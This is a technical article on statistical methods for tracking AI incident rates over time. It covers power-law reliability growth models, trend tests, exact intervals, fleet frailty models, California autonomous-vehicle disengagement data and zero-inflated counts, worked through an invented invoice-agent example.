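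A chi-squared variable with 20 degrees of freedom has a mean of 20 and exceeds 36.8 about 1.2 per cent of the time. This one-sided p-value of about 0.01 is fairly strong evidence that incidents became rarer. NIST's prototype gives nearly the same result, with a statistic of 37.23 and a p-value of 0.011.

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* reserves the one-sided test for cases where the analyst expects improvement or, at worst, no change. That expectation is reasonable for a hardware test with a review board, but harder to defend for an AI system, because retraining can introduce new faults. An operator who also wants to detect deterioration should double the p-value, to about 0.025 here.

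The test can miss a trend that reverses. Suppose five incidents occur at 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250, and five more at 750, 800, 850, 900 and 950. The intensity is clearly not constant, but the statistic is 22.0 and the p-value is 0.34, because the early incidents raise the sum and the late ones lower it. Lindqvist gives the same warning about systems whose failure rate falls and then rises.

Clustered incidents cause the opposite error. If the invoice company had logged its first incident as six separate wrong payments with one cause, the record would have 15 incidents instead of ten. β̂ would drop to 0.36 and the statistic would rise to 82.8 on 30 degrees of freedom, with a p-value far below 0.001, even though the five extra entries add no independent evidence.

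### How precise the estimate is

Lindqvist's argument also gives an exact interval for β. Under the power law, (tᵢ/T)^β is uniform between 0 and 1, so 2β Σ ln(T/tᵢ) has a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom whatever the value of β. With 20 degrees of freedom, 95 per cent of the distribution lies between 9.59 and 34.17. Dividing both limits by 2 Σ ln(T/tᵢ), which is 36.8 here, gives a 95 per cent interval for β of 0.26 to 0.93.

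Across this wide range of β, the fall in intensity for every tenfold increase in exposure varies from 82 per cent at β = 0.26 to 15 per cent at β = 0.93. The company can be fairly confident that its agents are improving, but it has only a rough idea of how fast.

Software may report a different interval. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds* lists two methods, Crow's own and one based on the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher method approximates the uncertainty from the curvature of the likelihood. With ten incidents, it gives 0.29 to 1.01 on a logarithmic scale, which includes 1, so an analyst using it might conclude there was no clear trend. The exact interval takes no more effort and is the better choice when incidents are few.

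The formula for β̂ does not contain the number of deployments. If the company had twice as many agents from the start, and the additional ones did the same amount of work with no incidents, every incident time on the fleet clock would double, and so would T. The ratios T/tᵢ would stay the same, and so would β̂, its interval and the p-value. Only the intensity would change, falling by half. A fleet of 10,000 agents with ten incidents therefore gives no more information about β than a fleet of 20 with ten, and larger fleets help only because they usually have more incidents.

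The table shows how the 95 per cent interval narrows if β̂ stays at 0.544.

| Incidents | 95 per cent interval for β |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 to 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.26 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.33 to 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.39 to 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.66 |

Slower improvement is harder to detect. If β̂ were 0.66, about the average for the military programmes described earlier, the interval would exclude 1 only with 18 or more incidents. An operator whose system rarely fails may take years to record that many, unless it also counts near misses.

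The current intensity is even less certain than β, because its estimate also depends on how many incidents happened to occur. NIST gives an approximate interval for its reciprocal, the mean exposure between incidents at the end of the window. For the invoice agents, the corrected estimate is 204 thousand task-hours between incidents, with a 95 per cent interval of 77 to 583 thousand. The corresponding interval for the intensity is 0.0017 to 0.013 incidents per thousand task-hours, which includes the overall average of 0.010. This is compatible with the decline found by the trend test, because the test uses only how the incidents are spread over the window, while the interval also includes uncertainty in the total number of incidents, which was ten but could easily have been seven or fourteen.

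Alenezi and Tsokos try to estimate β more precisely with a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior distribution of plausible values of β. In their simulations with 40 failures, its mean squared error was about a twentieth of that of maximum likelihood. However, they drew the true values of β from the same distribution they used as the prior, so the prior already indicated roughly where the true values lay. They also found that the estimate was sensitive to the choice of prior. Nobody yet has a collection of past values of β for AI systems from which to build a prior, and with only ten incidents, one based on military hardware could easily determine the result.

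### Checking the fit

A trend test can reject a constant intensity without showing that the power law is the right alternative. NIST recommends starting with a plot of the cumulative number of incidents against exposure, which is straight if there is no trend and flattens if the system is improving. The analyst then draws the fitted curve λ̂t^β̂ over the steps of the data. The curve must meet the data at T, so the analyst looks for a misfit in the middle of the plot.

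The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the distance between the curve and the data. If the model is right, the values (tᵢ/T)^β are scattered uniformly between 0 and 1. The statistic compares each one with the midpoint of its step, using the corrected estimate β̄:

C = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (tᵢ/T)^β̄ − (2i − 1)/(2n) ]²

A large C means a poor fit. For ten incidents, ReliaSoft lists critical values of 0.167 at the 10 per cent level and 0.212 at the 5 per cent level. The invoice agents have a C of 0.014, which is unrealistically low because the invented data are too regular. NIST's ten real failures have a C of 0.054, also well below the critical values. The test needs a record without gaps, because a month of lost logs would look the same as a month without incidents.

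The power law would fit poorly if, for example, the invoice agents had an incident every 40 thousand task-hours until the company made one very good fix at 400 thousand. Nine incidents occur at 40, 80 and so on up to 360, and only one more follows, at 700. On the cumulative plot, the data rise in a straight line and then go almost flat. The fitted curve, with a β̂ of 0.605, can't bend sharply enough to match. It gives 5.7 incidents by 400, when nine have occurred, and 4.3 after that, when only one occurs. Its current intensity of 0.0061 per thousand task-hours is well over three times the rate observed since the fix.

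C is 0.208 here, just below the 5 per cent critical value, even though the incident rate fell by more than 90 per cent in a single day. The test has little power with ten incidents, so passing it shows only that the data don't clearly contradict the model. The plot is more informative than the statistic in this case. An analyst who sees a corner in the plot at the date of a known patch should compare the rates before and after it, or use software such as the R function *Non-Homogeneous Poisson Process Model for Repairable Systems*, which can fit a separate power law on each side of a chosen breakpoint.

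For grouped counts, a chi-squared test of observed against expected numbers checks the fit. The Department of Defense merges neighbouring groups until each has at least five expected failures, then subtracts two from the number of groups to get the degrees of freedom. Its example is an aircraft with 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures in successive blocks of 20 flight hours. The fitted β is 0.753, and the statistic of 5.5 is below the critical value of 7.8, so the test doesn't reject the power law, even though the second block had 16 failures against an expected 10. Ten incidents would make at most two groups, which leaves no degrees of freedom, so a company with so few can't run this test.

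### Where the clock starts

The power law depends on ratios of times, so its results change if the analyst moves the starting point, a weakness that a constant-rate model doesn't have.

Suppose the invoice company had run a pilot of 100 thousand task-hours before launch, with no incidents. Counting the pilot adds 100 to every incident time and raises T to 1,100. The same ten incidents then give a β̂ of 0.81, and the p-value for a trend rises from 0.01 to 0.22, so little evidence of improvement remains. The company should include the pilot if the agents did the same work under the same monitoring. If staff checked each payment before it went out, the pilot was a different system and time should be measured from launch. The company has to decide this based on how the pilot was run, before it knows which choice makes its fixes look more effective.

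If logging had begun only at 100 thousand task-hours, after the first tenth of the exposure, the company would have records of just the last seven incidents. ReliaSoft's procedure for combining systems that run side by side subtracts the start of the record from all times, as if the system had been new when logging began. This gives a β̂ of 0.64 and a p-value of 0.08. A sounder approach keeps the original times and replaces λT^β in the likelihood with λ(T^β − S^β), where S is the time at which logging began. The estimate is then 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.57. Losing the early records removes nearly all the information about β, so the remaining data are compatible with anything from rapid improvement to deterioration.

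The model's intensity is infinite at time zero, but this barely affects predicted counts because the area under the curve is finite. The fitted model expects only 0.23 incidents in the first thousand task-hours. However, the logarithm of T/t has no upper limit as t approaches zero, so a single incident within minutes of launch can dominate the fit. An analyst can refit the model without the first incident to see how much the estimates change.

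The Department of Defense intends the Crow-AMSAA model for use within a single test phase. For a deployed system, the closest equivalent to a new phase is the replacement of the underlying AI model, which removes many old faults and may introduce new ones. Restarting the clock at that date is defensible, but it discards all the earlier incidents, and the company may have to wait a long time before it can estimate β again.

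### A decline that never levels off

The power law's endless decline matters little over short periods but more over long ones. For the next thousand units of exposure, the invoice agents' curve predicts 4.6 incidents, compared with 5.4 if the intensity stayed at its current level. Over the next nine thousand units, it predicts 25 incidents, compared with 49 at the current intensity.

ReliaSoft assumes that once improvements stop, incidents continue at the last estimated intensity. That is the sensible default for a company that has stopped issuing fixes. The National Research Council opposes using growth models for forecasts without comprehensive validation. It expects that such validation would regularly show that the models cannot predict reliability beyond the very near future. It also suspects that many analysts use the models only to fit curves, and doubts that they would clearly beat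 ordinary regression for that purpose.

Jones, a systems engineer at NASA, proposes a repair called the abcd model, which adds a phase with a constant rate. It describes the cumulative failure rate, the number of failures to date divided by the time to date:

n(t)/t = at^(−b) + c up to a time t_d, and c + d afterwards

Here b is how fast the rate falls early on, c is the rate from faults that nobody will fix, and d = a·t_d^(−b) is the rate from faults that further work could still remove. For Crow's 56 failures, Jones estimates a rate of 1.37t^(−0.99) + 0.14 for the first 100 hours and a constant 0.15 after that. The model is well motivated, because the last points on Duane's plot of these data lie above the fitted line, as they would if improvement had stopped.

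The model is less informative than it appears, because it describes the average failure rate to date and not the intensity. Multiplying the first formula by t gives a count of very nearly 1.37 + 0.14t, which is a constant rate of 0.14 failures an hour plus one or two extra failures at the start. The maximum likelihood estimate is also consistent with a constant rate. With 56 failures and a β̂ of 0.927, the exact 95 per cent interval is 0.70 to 1.19, and the p-value for a decline is about 0.27. Jones objects to the military handbook's description of this growth as statistically significant, and this test supports the objection. However, it also implies that the data contain little growth for the abcd model to describe.

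A system that nobody fixes can produce a value of b close to 1, which Jones reads as a sign that engineers are finding and fixing faults well. This can happen when the first failure comes early by chance, because that failure's contribution to the cumulative rate shrinks as 1/t.

Jones's later paper, *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, applies the two-phase pattern to 14 data sets. The cumulative rate ended below its starting value in ten of them, and nine had a final exponent near 1. But the starting value is one divided by the time of the first failure. In a system with a constant rate, this is higher than the final average about 63 per cent of the time, so around nine of 14 data sets would show a decline by chance. The size of the declines is better evidence of improvement. The final rate was less than a tenth of the initial one in five data sets, compared with the one or two expected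 by chance, so some of these systems probably had early faults that went away. The 2024 paper reported a decline in all 14 of its data sets, but in several the failure rate listed seems to be the time of the first failure. For one set it gives an initial rate of 6.60, while the later paper gives the reciprocal, 0.152.

A more direct correction is to add the constant to the intensity itself, so that the expected count becomes λt^β + ct. Maximum likelihood can estimate all three parameters, and c is the rate that would remain however long patching continued. Many incidents are needed late in the record to distinguish such a floor from a slow decline. The invoice agents had only two incidents in the last 400 thousand task-hours, so a floor of zero fits their data about as well as a floor not far below the current intensity.

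## Pooling deployments and testing whether they differ

The invoice company's ten incidents came from a fleet of agents, but the analysis pooled them without regard to which agent made each wrong payment. This matters little if all the agents are about equally prone to incidents. But if a few agents cause most of the incidents, the average rate describes hardly any of the agents, and it can fall just because those few stop running.

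### How incident processes add up

If the deployments' incidents follow independent Poisson processes, the fleet's incidents also follow a Poisson process, whose intensity is the sum of the deployments' intensities. If the deployments also start together and have expected counts λ₁t^β, λ₂t^β and so on by time t, with a common β, the fleet's expected count is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t^β, a power law with the same β. A fleet can therefore contain deployments with very high and very low incident rates and still follow the power law, provided those rates fall by the same proportion over time.

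When deployments have different values of β, no single β describes their combined incident count over time. Suppose one account has an expected count of t^0.5 and another has an expected count of t. The β that matches their combined record at a given moment is the current intensity divided by the average rate to date. It rises from 0.75 at t = 1 to 0.95 at t = 100, because the account that isn't improving contributes a growing share of the incidents. An analyst with only the combined record would think that improvement had nearly stopped, although one account is still improving as before.

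The analysis also assumes that incidents in different accounts are independent. If an error spreads from agent to agent, or a tool they all use goes down, twenty accounts can have an incident in the same minute from a single cause.

One way to put a fleet's incidents on a single timeline is to lay the systems' records end to end, as ReliaSoft's *Fleet Data Analysis* does. If one system fails at 3 and 7 hours in a 10-hour record, and another fails at 4, 9 and 13 hours in a 15-hour record, the combined failure times are 3, 7, 14, 19 and 23 on a 25-hour timeline. Putting the second system first would change them to 4, 9, 13, 18 and 22, so ReliaSoft recommends ordering the systems randomly and grouping the failures into counts per interval. The timeline mixes old and new systems, so the β fitted to it can be close to 1 even if every system is wearing out.

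This is useful for ReliaSoft's projection method, which needs a β of 1, but it is a bad way to judge patches because a change that reached 200 accounts on one day would appear at 200 different places on the timeline. The fleet clock used for the invoice agents avoids this by running all deployments side by side.

### Estimates for a whole fleet

In *Practical Methods for Analyzing the Reliability of Repairable Systems*, Crow tells analysts to check that the systems they pool have the same configuration, maintenance policy and operating environment. For AI agents, that would mean the same version and permissions and a similar mix of requests. Crow also wants a random sample that includes systems without failures, counted as zeros.

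The likelihood for the fleet is the product of the deployments' likelihoods. Suppose deployment j is under observation from Sⱼ to Tⱼ and has incidents at times tᵢⱼ, and the m deployments have n incidents altogether. Asfaw (2013), in *A Simulation Study of Statistical Inference in Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, gives the logarithm of the likelihood as

ln L = n ln λ + n ln β + (β − 1) ΣΣ ln tᵢⱼ − λ Σ (Tⱼ^β − Sⱼ^β)

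If every window runs from 0 to the same T, the estimates are

β̂ = n / ΣΣ ln(T/tᵢⱼ)

λ̂ = n / (mT^β̂)

The formula for β̂ is the same as for a single system, and λ̂ is now estimated per deployment. Crow's example has three systems, each observed for 2,000 hours, with 6, 7 and 5 failures. The logarithms in the formula add up to 12.44, so β̂ is 18/12.44, or 1.45. Crow reads this as possible wear-out and suggests checking the confidence interval. The exact 95 per cent interval is 0.86 to 2.19, which includes 1, so the evidence for wear-out is weak.

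Most real fleets have unequal windows, because deployments join and leave at different times. The estimates then have to satisfy two equations together:

λ̂ = n / Σ (Tⱼ^β̂ − Sⱼ^β̂)

n/β̂ + ΣΣ ln tᵢⱼ = λ̂ Σ (Tⱼ^β̂ ln Tⱼ − Sⱼ^β̂ ln Sⱼ)

A computer solves these equations the same way it solves the one for grouped counts. Another of Crow's invented examples has 11 systems with windows between 1,124 and 1,593 hours. The systems have 11 failures in total, and five of them have none. The equations give a β̂ of about 1.06. The five systems without failures add nothing to the sum of ln tᵢⱼ, but they are included in the sums that contain Tⱼ. Leaving them out would raise the average rate from 0.71 to 1.38 failures per thousand hours.

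Using the equal-window formula on unequal windows can produce a false trend. Suppose all accounts have the same constant intensity, but half of them leave after 250 of the 1,000 hours. If the analyst sets T to 1,000 for every account, β̂ will be around 0.78. The fleet appears to improve because fewer accounts remain in the later hours.

### When deployments differ

Analysts usually allow for differences by giving each deployment its own multiplier u, called a frailty. A deployment with u = 2 has twice the common intensity at every moment. Analysts can't observe u, and assume that it comes from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance φ. If φ is zero, all deployments have the same intensity. If φ is 0.25, the multipliers have a standard deviation of 0.5, so it would not be unusual for one deployment to have three times the intensity of another.

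Because u is unknown, the analyst averages the likelihood over all its possible values. Write w(t) for the common intensity and μⱼ for the expected count of a deployment with u = 1. For a given u, a deployment with nⱼ incidents contributes the product of the intensities at its incident times, multiplied by u^nⱼ e^(−uμⱼ). The gamma density is proportional to u^(1/φ−1) e^(−u/φ). Multiplying the two gives another expression of the gamma form, so the integral over u has an exact solution:

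Lⱼ = [Π w(tᵢⱼ)] × Γ(nⱼ + 1/φ) / [Γ(1/φ) φ^(1/φ) (μⱼ + 1/φ)^(nⱼ + 1/φ)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the power law, w(t) is λβt^(β−1) and μⱼ is λ(Tⱼ^β − Sⱼ^β). This convenience is the main reason for choosing the gamma distribution, and Asfaw says the choice has no physical justification.

The number of incidents in a deployment then has a negative binomial distribution. *Blinded continuous information monitoring of recurrent event endpoints with time trends* (2019), a paper on clinical trials, gives its mean as μ and its variance as μ(1 + φμ). With φ = 0.5 and two expected incidents per deployment, the variance is 4, twice the Poisson value. With 0.1 expected incidents, it is 0.105 instead of 0.1, a difference too small to detect without a very large fleet. Records with few incidents per deployment therefore provide little information about φ.

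The model also estimates each deployment's multiplier, as (nⱼ + 1/φ)/(μⱼ + 1/φ). (Asfaw's version has φ in the denominator where it should have 1/φ.) With φ = 0.5 and two expected incidents, a deployment with six incidents gets an estimate of 2, although it had three times as many as expected. A deployment with no incidents gets 0.5. The estimates are closer to 1 than the raw ratios because some of the difference between deployments is probably luck.

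Asfaw shows that if all windows are equal, λ̂ and β̂ are exactly the same with and without frailty, so allowing for frailty doesn't change the estimated trend. Frailty does make λ̂ less precise. Asfaw simulated 10,000 data sets of 20 systems with a true β of 0.75 and about 11 failures per system. As φ rose from 0.001 to 1, the standard deviation of λ̂ doubled from 0.26 to 0.53, while that of β̂ rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. When the true φ was 1, its estimates averaged 0.79.

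When accounts are observed for different lengths of time, frailty can distort the trend. Suppose half the accounts have three incidents per thousand task-hours, the other half have one, and all the higher-rate accounts cancel halfway through the year. The fleet's rate falls from two to one, although no account has become safer. The frailty model can allow for this if customers leave because of incidents in their own records, since those records show which accounts had high rates, but not if they leave for reasons related to their risk that the records don't show.

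A large φ doesn't prove that the deployments started out different. Asfaw also simulated identical systems in which each failure made later ones more likely, and fitted the frailty model to the results. When each earlier failure added 20 per cent of the baseline intensity, the average estimate of φ was 0.19, even though the systems were identical at the start. The average β̂ was 1.40, although the baseline exponent was 0.75. An agent that saves its own mistakes to memory and reuses them could behave like this. Its operator might conclude that the fleet was getting worse and that a few accounts were bad, when the fixes were working but the reused mistakes were cancelling out their effect.

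### Testing whether φ is zero

The likelihood ratio test fits the model with and without frailty and doubles the difference between the log-likelihoods. In an ordinary test of one parameter, this statistic has a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom if the simpler model is true. That result requires that the estimate can fall on either side of the true value. The frailty variance φ can't be negative, so φ = 0 lies on the boundary of its possible values.

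If the deployments are alike, their counts will vary less than the Poisson model predicts in about half of all samples. In those samples, the best estimate of φ is zero, and so is the statistic. In the other half, the statistic follows the chi-squared distribution if the samples are large. The right p-value for a positive statistic is therefore half the usual one, and the 5 per cent critical value is 2.71 instead of 3.84.

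Halving the p-value does not work in every case. *Boundary inference for the Makeham term in mortality models* (2026) deals with a constant added to the death rate, which corresponds to the constant c added to the incident intensity to allow for a floor. If the true frailty variance is zero and the analyst has to estimate it while testing for that constant, the test statistic does not in general follow a mixture of chi-squared distributions. A small estimate of φ isn't enough to choose the critical value, because the true variance could be zero or slightly positive. An operator who wants to test for a floor while allowing for frailty would do better to simulate the statistic's distribution.

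### Four fleets of autonomous vehicles

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) did the main field test of these methods on AI systems in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* as Min, Hong and colleagues (2022). They chose four companies that had tested extensively and used the disengagements those companies reported to California between December 2017 and November 2019.

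Disengagements are not crashes, and a test driver can start one by taking over, so the count depends partly on how cautious the drivers are. As Pan and colleagues point out, the count also misses hazardous behaviour that didn't lead to a takeover.

| Fleet | Vehicles | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 | 1.8 |
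| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 | 0.5 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 | 1.9 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 | 1.8 |

The vehicles were active for very different lengths of time, averaging 12.6 of the 24 months at Waymo and 6.8 at Cruise. Hong and colleagues accounted for this by multiplying a baseline rate per thousand miles, shared by the whole fleet on a given date, by the miles each vehicle drove that day. A parked vehicle therefore has no expected disengagements. The companies reported mileage only by month, so the researchers spread each month's miles evenly over its days.

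They then added a gamma frailty to the best-fitting curve for each fleet. The estimates of φ were 0.0001 for Waymo (p = 0.97), 0.0197 for Zoox (p = 0.84), and zero to four decimal places for Cruise (p = 0.997) and Pony AI (p = 0.99). The researchers concluded that vehicles differed little once mileage was taken into account. Using the ordinary chi-squared distribution instead of the boundary version made differences harder to detect, but halving the smallest p-value to correct for this still gives 0.42.

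A p-value of 0.99 means only that the estimate of φ was at or very near zero, which happens about half the time even if the vehicles are alike, so it is not strong evidence that they are the same. The size of the difference that the test could have missed is more informative. If all vehicles in a fleet had driven the same distance, the standard error of the estimate would be √(2/m)/μ when φ is zero. By this rough calculation, φ̂ would need to reach about 0.12 for Waymo, and about 0.25 for the other three, to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The test is therefore good evidence that a few very bad vehicles did not cause most of the disengagements, but it could easily have missed multipliers with a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.4.

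Pony AI's result needs more caution. All of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two vehicles that drove only about 10 miles a day each, or roughly 4,000 miles in total. The fitted curve for the fleet falls from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.1. The software may have been poor at first and improved a great deal, or those two vehicles may have had unusually hard routes or nervous drivers. The model can fit the early events with a high rate common to the whole fleet, so an estimated φ of zero doesn't rule out a problem with the two vehicles.

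### Which curve fits

Hong and colleagues did not fit the Crow-AMSAA power law. They compared three curves from software reliability, each for the cumulative count at a constant level of driving. The Musa-Okumoto curve is a logarithm, which keeps rising but ever more slowly. The Gompertz curve is S-shaped and approaches a ceiling. Their "Weibull" curve also has a ceiling:

θ₁[1 − e^(−θ₂t^θ₃)]

This model differs from the "Weibull process", which is another name for the Crow-AMSAA model. When t is small, its curve is close to θ₁θ₂t^θ₃, a power law with β = θ₃, but it later levels off at θ₁, whereas the power law has no upper limit. For Pony AI, θ₃ is 0.63, which would look typical for β in a reliability growth programme. But by the end of the two years, the fitted curve had reached 95 per cent of its ceiling, and its rate was about a twentieth of what this power law would give.

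The fourth candidate was a spline, a flexible curve that is built from smooth pieces and can only go up. Hong and colleagues compared all four by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the likelihood rises and increases with each additional parameter. A lower AIC is better, and differences of less than about 2 mean little.

| Fleet | Musa-Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
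| Waymo | 2769.8 | 2769.7 | 2770.6 | 2756.2 |
| Cruise | 2051.3 | 2047.4 | 2048.3 | 2046.1 |
| Pony AI | 499.8 | 504.6 | 498.7 | 479.7 |
| Zoox | 687.7 | 689.6 | 689.4 | 688.8 |

For Waymo, the three simple curves are practically tied and the spline is clearly better. The spline's advantage is even larger for Pony AI, where none of the simple curves follows the observed counts well, but it is too small to matter for Cruise. For Zoox, the Musa-Okumoto curve has the lowest AIC, but the fitted curve is just a constant rate of 0.59 per thousand miles. A constant-rate model would have the same likelihood with one fewer parameter, so its AIC would be 2 lower.

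The researchers also drew 95 per cent confidence bands around the splines by repeatedly giving the vehicles random weights and refitting. For Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, all three simple curves stay inside the band. This is weak support for the curves in a small fleet such as Zoox's, which had 32 vehicles. In the researchers' simulations, the bands contained the true curve too rarely when there were few vehicles, and coverage came close to 95 per cent only with more than about 200.

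These results don't show that the power law would have failed. It includes a constant rate as a special case, so it would have fit Zoox's data. But any smooth curve that bends only one way would have fit Waymo's and Pony AI's data poorly, because their rates varied in ways that only the spline could capture.

### The same events by month

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues, including Hong, analysed the same 479 disengagements in a simpler way. They added up each company's disengagements and miles by month and fitted a Poisson model in which the logarithm of the rate per mile changes by a constant amount b each month. A b of −0.072 means the rate falls by about 7 per cent a month.

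Pan and colleagues then checked whether the monthly counts varied more than a Poisson model allows. For each month, they squared the difference between the observed and expected counts and divided it by the expected count. They then summed these values and divided by the degrees of freedom to get the dispersion ratio, which should be close to 1 under a Poisson model. If the ratio is higher, the Poisson standard errors are too small, so they multiplied those errors by the square root of the ratio. The last column below converts b and its corrected standard error into a change over the two years, with a 95 per cent interval.

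| Fleet | b | Dispersion ratio | Corrected standard error | Change in rate over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −40% (−72% to +28%) |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −82% (−90% to −69%) |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −97% (−99.6% to −78%) |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | +21% (−59% to +257%) |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly had fewer disengagements per mile over time, although much of Pony AI's decline must come from the same two vehicles. Zoox's estimated rate was flat, but so uncertain that the true rate could have halved or tripled. Waymo's slope was indistinguishable from zero after the correction, though it had seemed close to significant with the Poisson standard error of 0.011. Pan and colleagues say the honest course is to keep monitoring and not report progress.

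Hong and colleagues had concluded that Waymo's rate fell from near 0.1 to about 0.05 per thousand miles. The two estimates are similar in size and differ mostly in how certain they are. The Gompertz parameters imply a less steady decline than the summary suggests, with a rate of 0.076 at the start, 0.094 after about eight months and 0.056 at the end. A straight line fitted to a rate that rises and then falls will have a shallow slope.

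The frailty test compares vehicles and the dispersion ratio compares months, so the first could find no excess variation in the same events where the second found a good deal. For example, a fleet might have ten identical vehicles running for ten months. Each vehicle's expected number of disengagements is 0.1 a month in half the months and 0.3 in the other half, perhaps because the company has released a worse version or moved to busier streets. Every vehicle's total has an expected value of 2 and varies as a Poisson count should, so there is no excess variation between vehicles for the frailty test to detect. The fleet's expected monthly total is 1 in half the months and 3 in the other half, which gives a dispersion ratio of about 1.5.

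The AIC scores support the same explanation, that whatever disturbed the rates probably acted on many vehicles at once and lasted for weeks. The spline beat the best simple curve by 13 and 19 points in Waymo's and Pony AI's fleets, which had the high dispersion ratios, but had little or no advantage in Cruise's and Zoox's fleets, where the ratios were close to 1. Pan and colleagues suggest clustered months, changes in the make-up of the fleet and the mix of routes as possible causes, but their correction only widens the intervals and can't identify the cause.

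This pattern is likely to be common for operators of AI agents, because all accounts receive the same model update on the same day. An operator who tests only for differences between accounts, finds none, and then uses Poisson standard errors for the trend will be too confident, because variation between months needs a separate check.

### Irregular outages of machine-learning services

The vehicle data cover only two years. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025) covers seven years of outages in machine-learning services that reach billions of devices. The record includes rises, falls and stable periods, with a marked improvement after about 40 months.

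Yim objects to software growth models that assume a fixed stock of defects at the start of testing. Services that change daily or weekly keep acquiring new defects while engineers remove old ones, and many outages come from operational mistakes. The objection applies directly to the Gompertz and Weibull curves, because their ceiling on the expected count amounts to a limited stock of faults. It applies less directly to the power law, which has no ceiling, but a power law's intensity can't fall for a year and then rise, so it would also miss much of what happened in these services.

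Yim's statistical evidence for the objection is weaker than the argument for it. Yim fitted 56 standard probability distributions, not the growth models, to the cumulative share of outages. The two that fit best overall, the beta and the wrapped Cauchy, each have two parameters, so Yim infers that one parameter is too few. But for the monthly data, the uniform distribution, which has no shape parameter, had a p-value of 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the beta. Only the daily data clearly favoured the more complicated distributions, and even there the beta's p-value was just 0.035.

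The forecasting results are more useful. Yim predicted each month's total from the preceding months, using the first year for training and the other six for testing. The average error of a six-month moving average was about 18 per cent of an average month's outages. TimesFM, a large model pretrained on time series, did only 1.3 per cent better, or 12.4 per cent better when Yim squared the errors, which penalises large errors more heavily. In the last two years, when outages were steadier, the moving average was more accurate.

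Yim also forecast the seventh year's total for outages caused by experiments, the most common of the eight causes Yim tracked. An autoregressive model, which predicts each month as a weighted sum of recent ones, gave a forecast at the start of the year that was 6 per cent too low. The moving average was 2 per cent too high and TimesFM 9 per cent too low. These errors are small largely because monthly errors cancelled out in the total. The autoregressive model's monthly forecasts were off by about a fifth on average. Nearly correct forecasts based on past counts are what one would expect if that year's mitigation work had changed nothing, though Yim regards the small errors as support for its effectiveness. The data also contain no measure of use, so one can't calculate a rate from them.

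## Judging whether there are too many incident-free deployments

A structural zero is a deployment whose multiplier on the common intensity is exactly zero, which is the most extreme difference possible between deployments. Many incident-free accounts are normal in any fleet where incidents are rare. If an operator has hundreds of accounts and most have had no incidents, that does not by itself show that many are structural zeros.

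### How many zeros chance produces

A fleet can be 95 per cent incident-free without having more zeros than a Poisson model predicts. Suppose 1,000 deployments with the same exposure and intensity have 50 incidents between them. The expected count is 0.05 per deployment, so the Poisson probability of no incidents is e^(−0.05), or 0.951. About 951 deployments should have none, 48 should have one, and about one should have two or more.

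If the 50 incidents all happened in different deployments, 950 deployments would have none. Each repeat, meaning a second or later incident in the same deployment, leaves one more deployment without any. Checking for too many zeros is therefore the same as checking for too many repeats, which is often easier. The refund agent had ten more incident-free accounts than the Poisson formula predicts, which looks like a small excess, but its 23 incidents fell on 12 accounts, so 11 were repeats, when chance would produce about one.

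Unequal exposure raises the expected number of incident-free deployments. If 1,000 deployments each have an expected count of one incident, about 368 should have none. If half have an expected count of 0.2 and half 1.8, the expected total is still 1,000 incidents, but about 492 deployments should have none. The lightly used half gains more incident-free deployments than the busy half loses, because e^(−μ) falls steeply at first and then flattens. The observed number of incident-free deployments should therefore be compared with the sum of e^(−μ) over all deployments, with each μ calculated from that deployment's own exposure. The correction is small when incidents are very rare. In the fleet with 50 incidents, expected counts of 0.01 in one half and 0.09 in the other would raise the expected number of incident-free deployments only from 951 to 952.

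Cruise's test fleet of 304 vehicles had 154 disengagements, or 0.51 per vehicle. If every vehicle had driven the same distance, we would expect about 183 to have had none. The expected number is higher because the distances differed. For instance, if half the vehicles had done 90 per cent of the driving, it would be 198.

Nobody seems to have published the observed number, and the summary by Hong and colleagues gives only fleet totals. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes the public files an analyst could use to count it. One file lists each disengagement with its date and vehicle identification number, and another gives every vehicle's monthly mileage.

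The frailty test on the Cruise fleet gives indirect evidence about whether some vehicles are immune, meaning that they can never disengage. If a share π of vehicles is immune and the rest are alike, the multipliers have a variance φ of π/(1 − π). The estimate of φ was practically zero, which counts against a large immune group. But the estimate had to reach about 0.25 to be significant, which corresponds to a π of 0.2, so the test could easily have missed an immune group that made up a tenth of the fleet.

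### Fifty incidents in twenty deployments

Suppose the 50 incidents fall on only 20 of the 1,000 deployments. Then 980 deployments have no incidents instead of 951, and 30 incidents occur on deployments that already had one, instead of just one. Independent incidents at one common rate can't plausibly explain this record, but at least three other explanations can.

The zero-inflated Poisson model assumes that a share π of deployments are structural zeros and that the others have a Poisson count with mean μ. To match the observed zeros and the observed total, the parameters must satisfy

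π + (1 − π)e^(−μ) = 0.98

(1 − π)μ = 0.05

Together these give μ/(1 − e^(−μ)) = 2.5, the average number of incidents per affected deployment. The solution is μ = 2.23 and π = 0.978. By these estimates, about 22 deployments could have had incidents, but two of them had none by chance.

A gamma frailty model has no immune group. Its probability of no incidents is (1 + 0.05φ)^(−1/φ), which equals 0.98 when the variance φ is about 79. A variance this large implies that about 87 per cent of deployments have less than a thousandth of the average rate, so most deployments are practically indistinguishable from immune ones over a single observation window.

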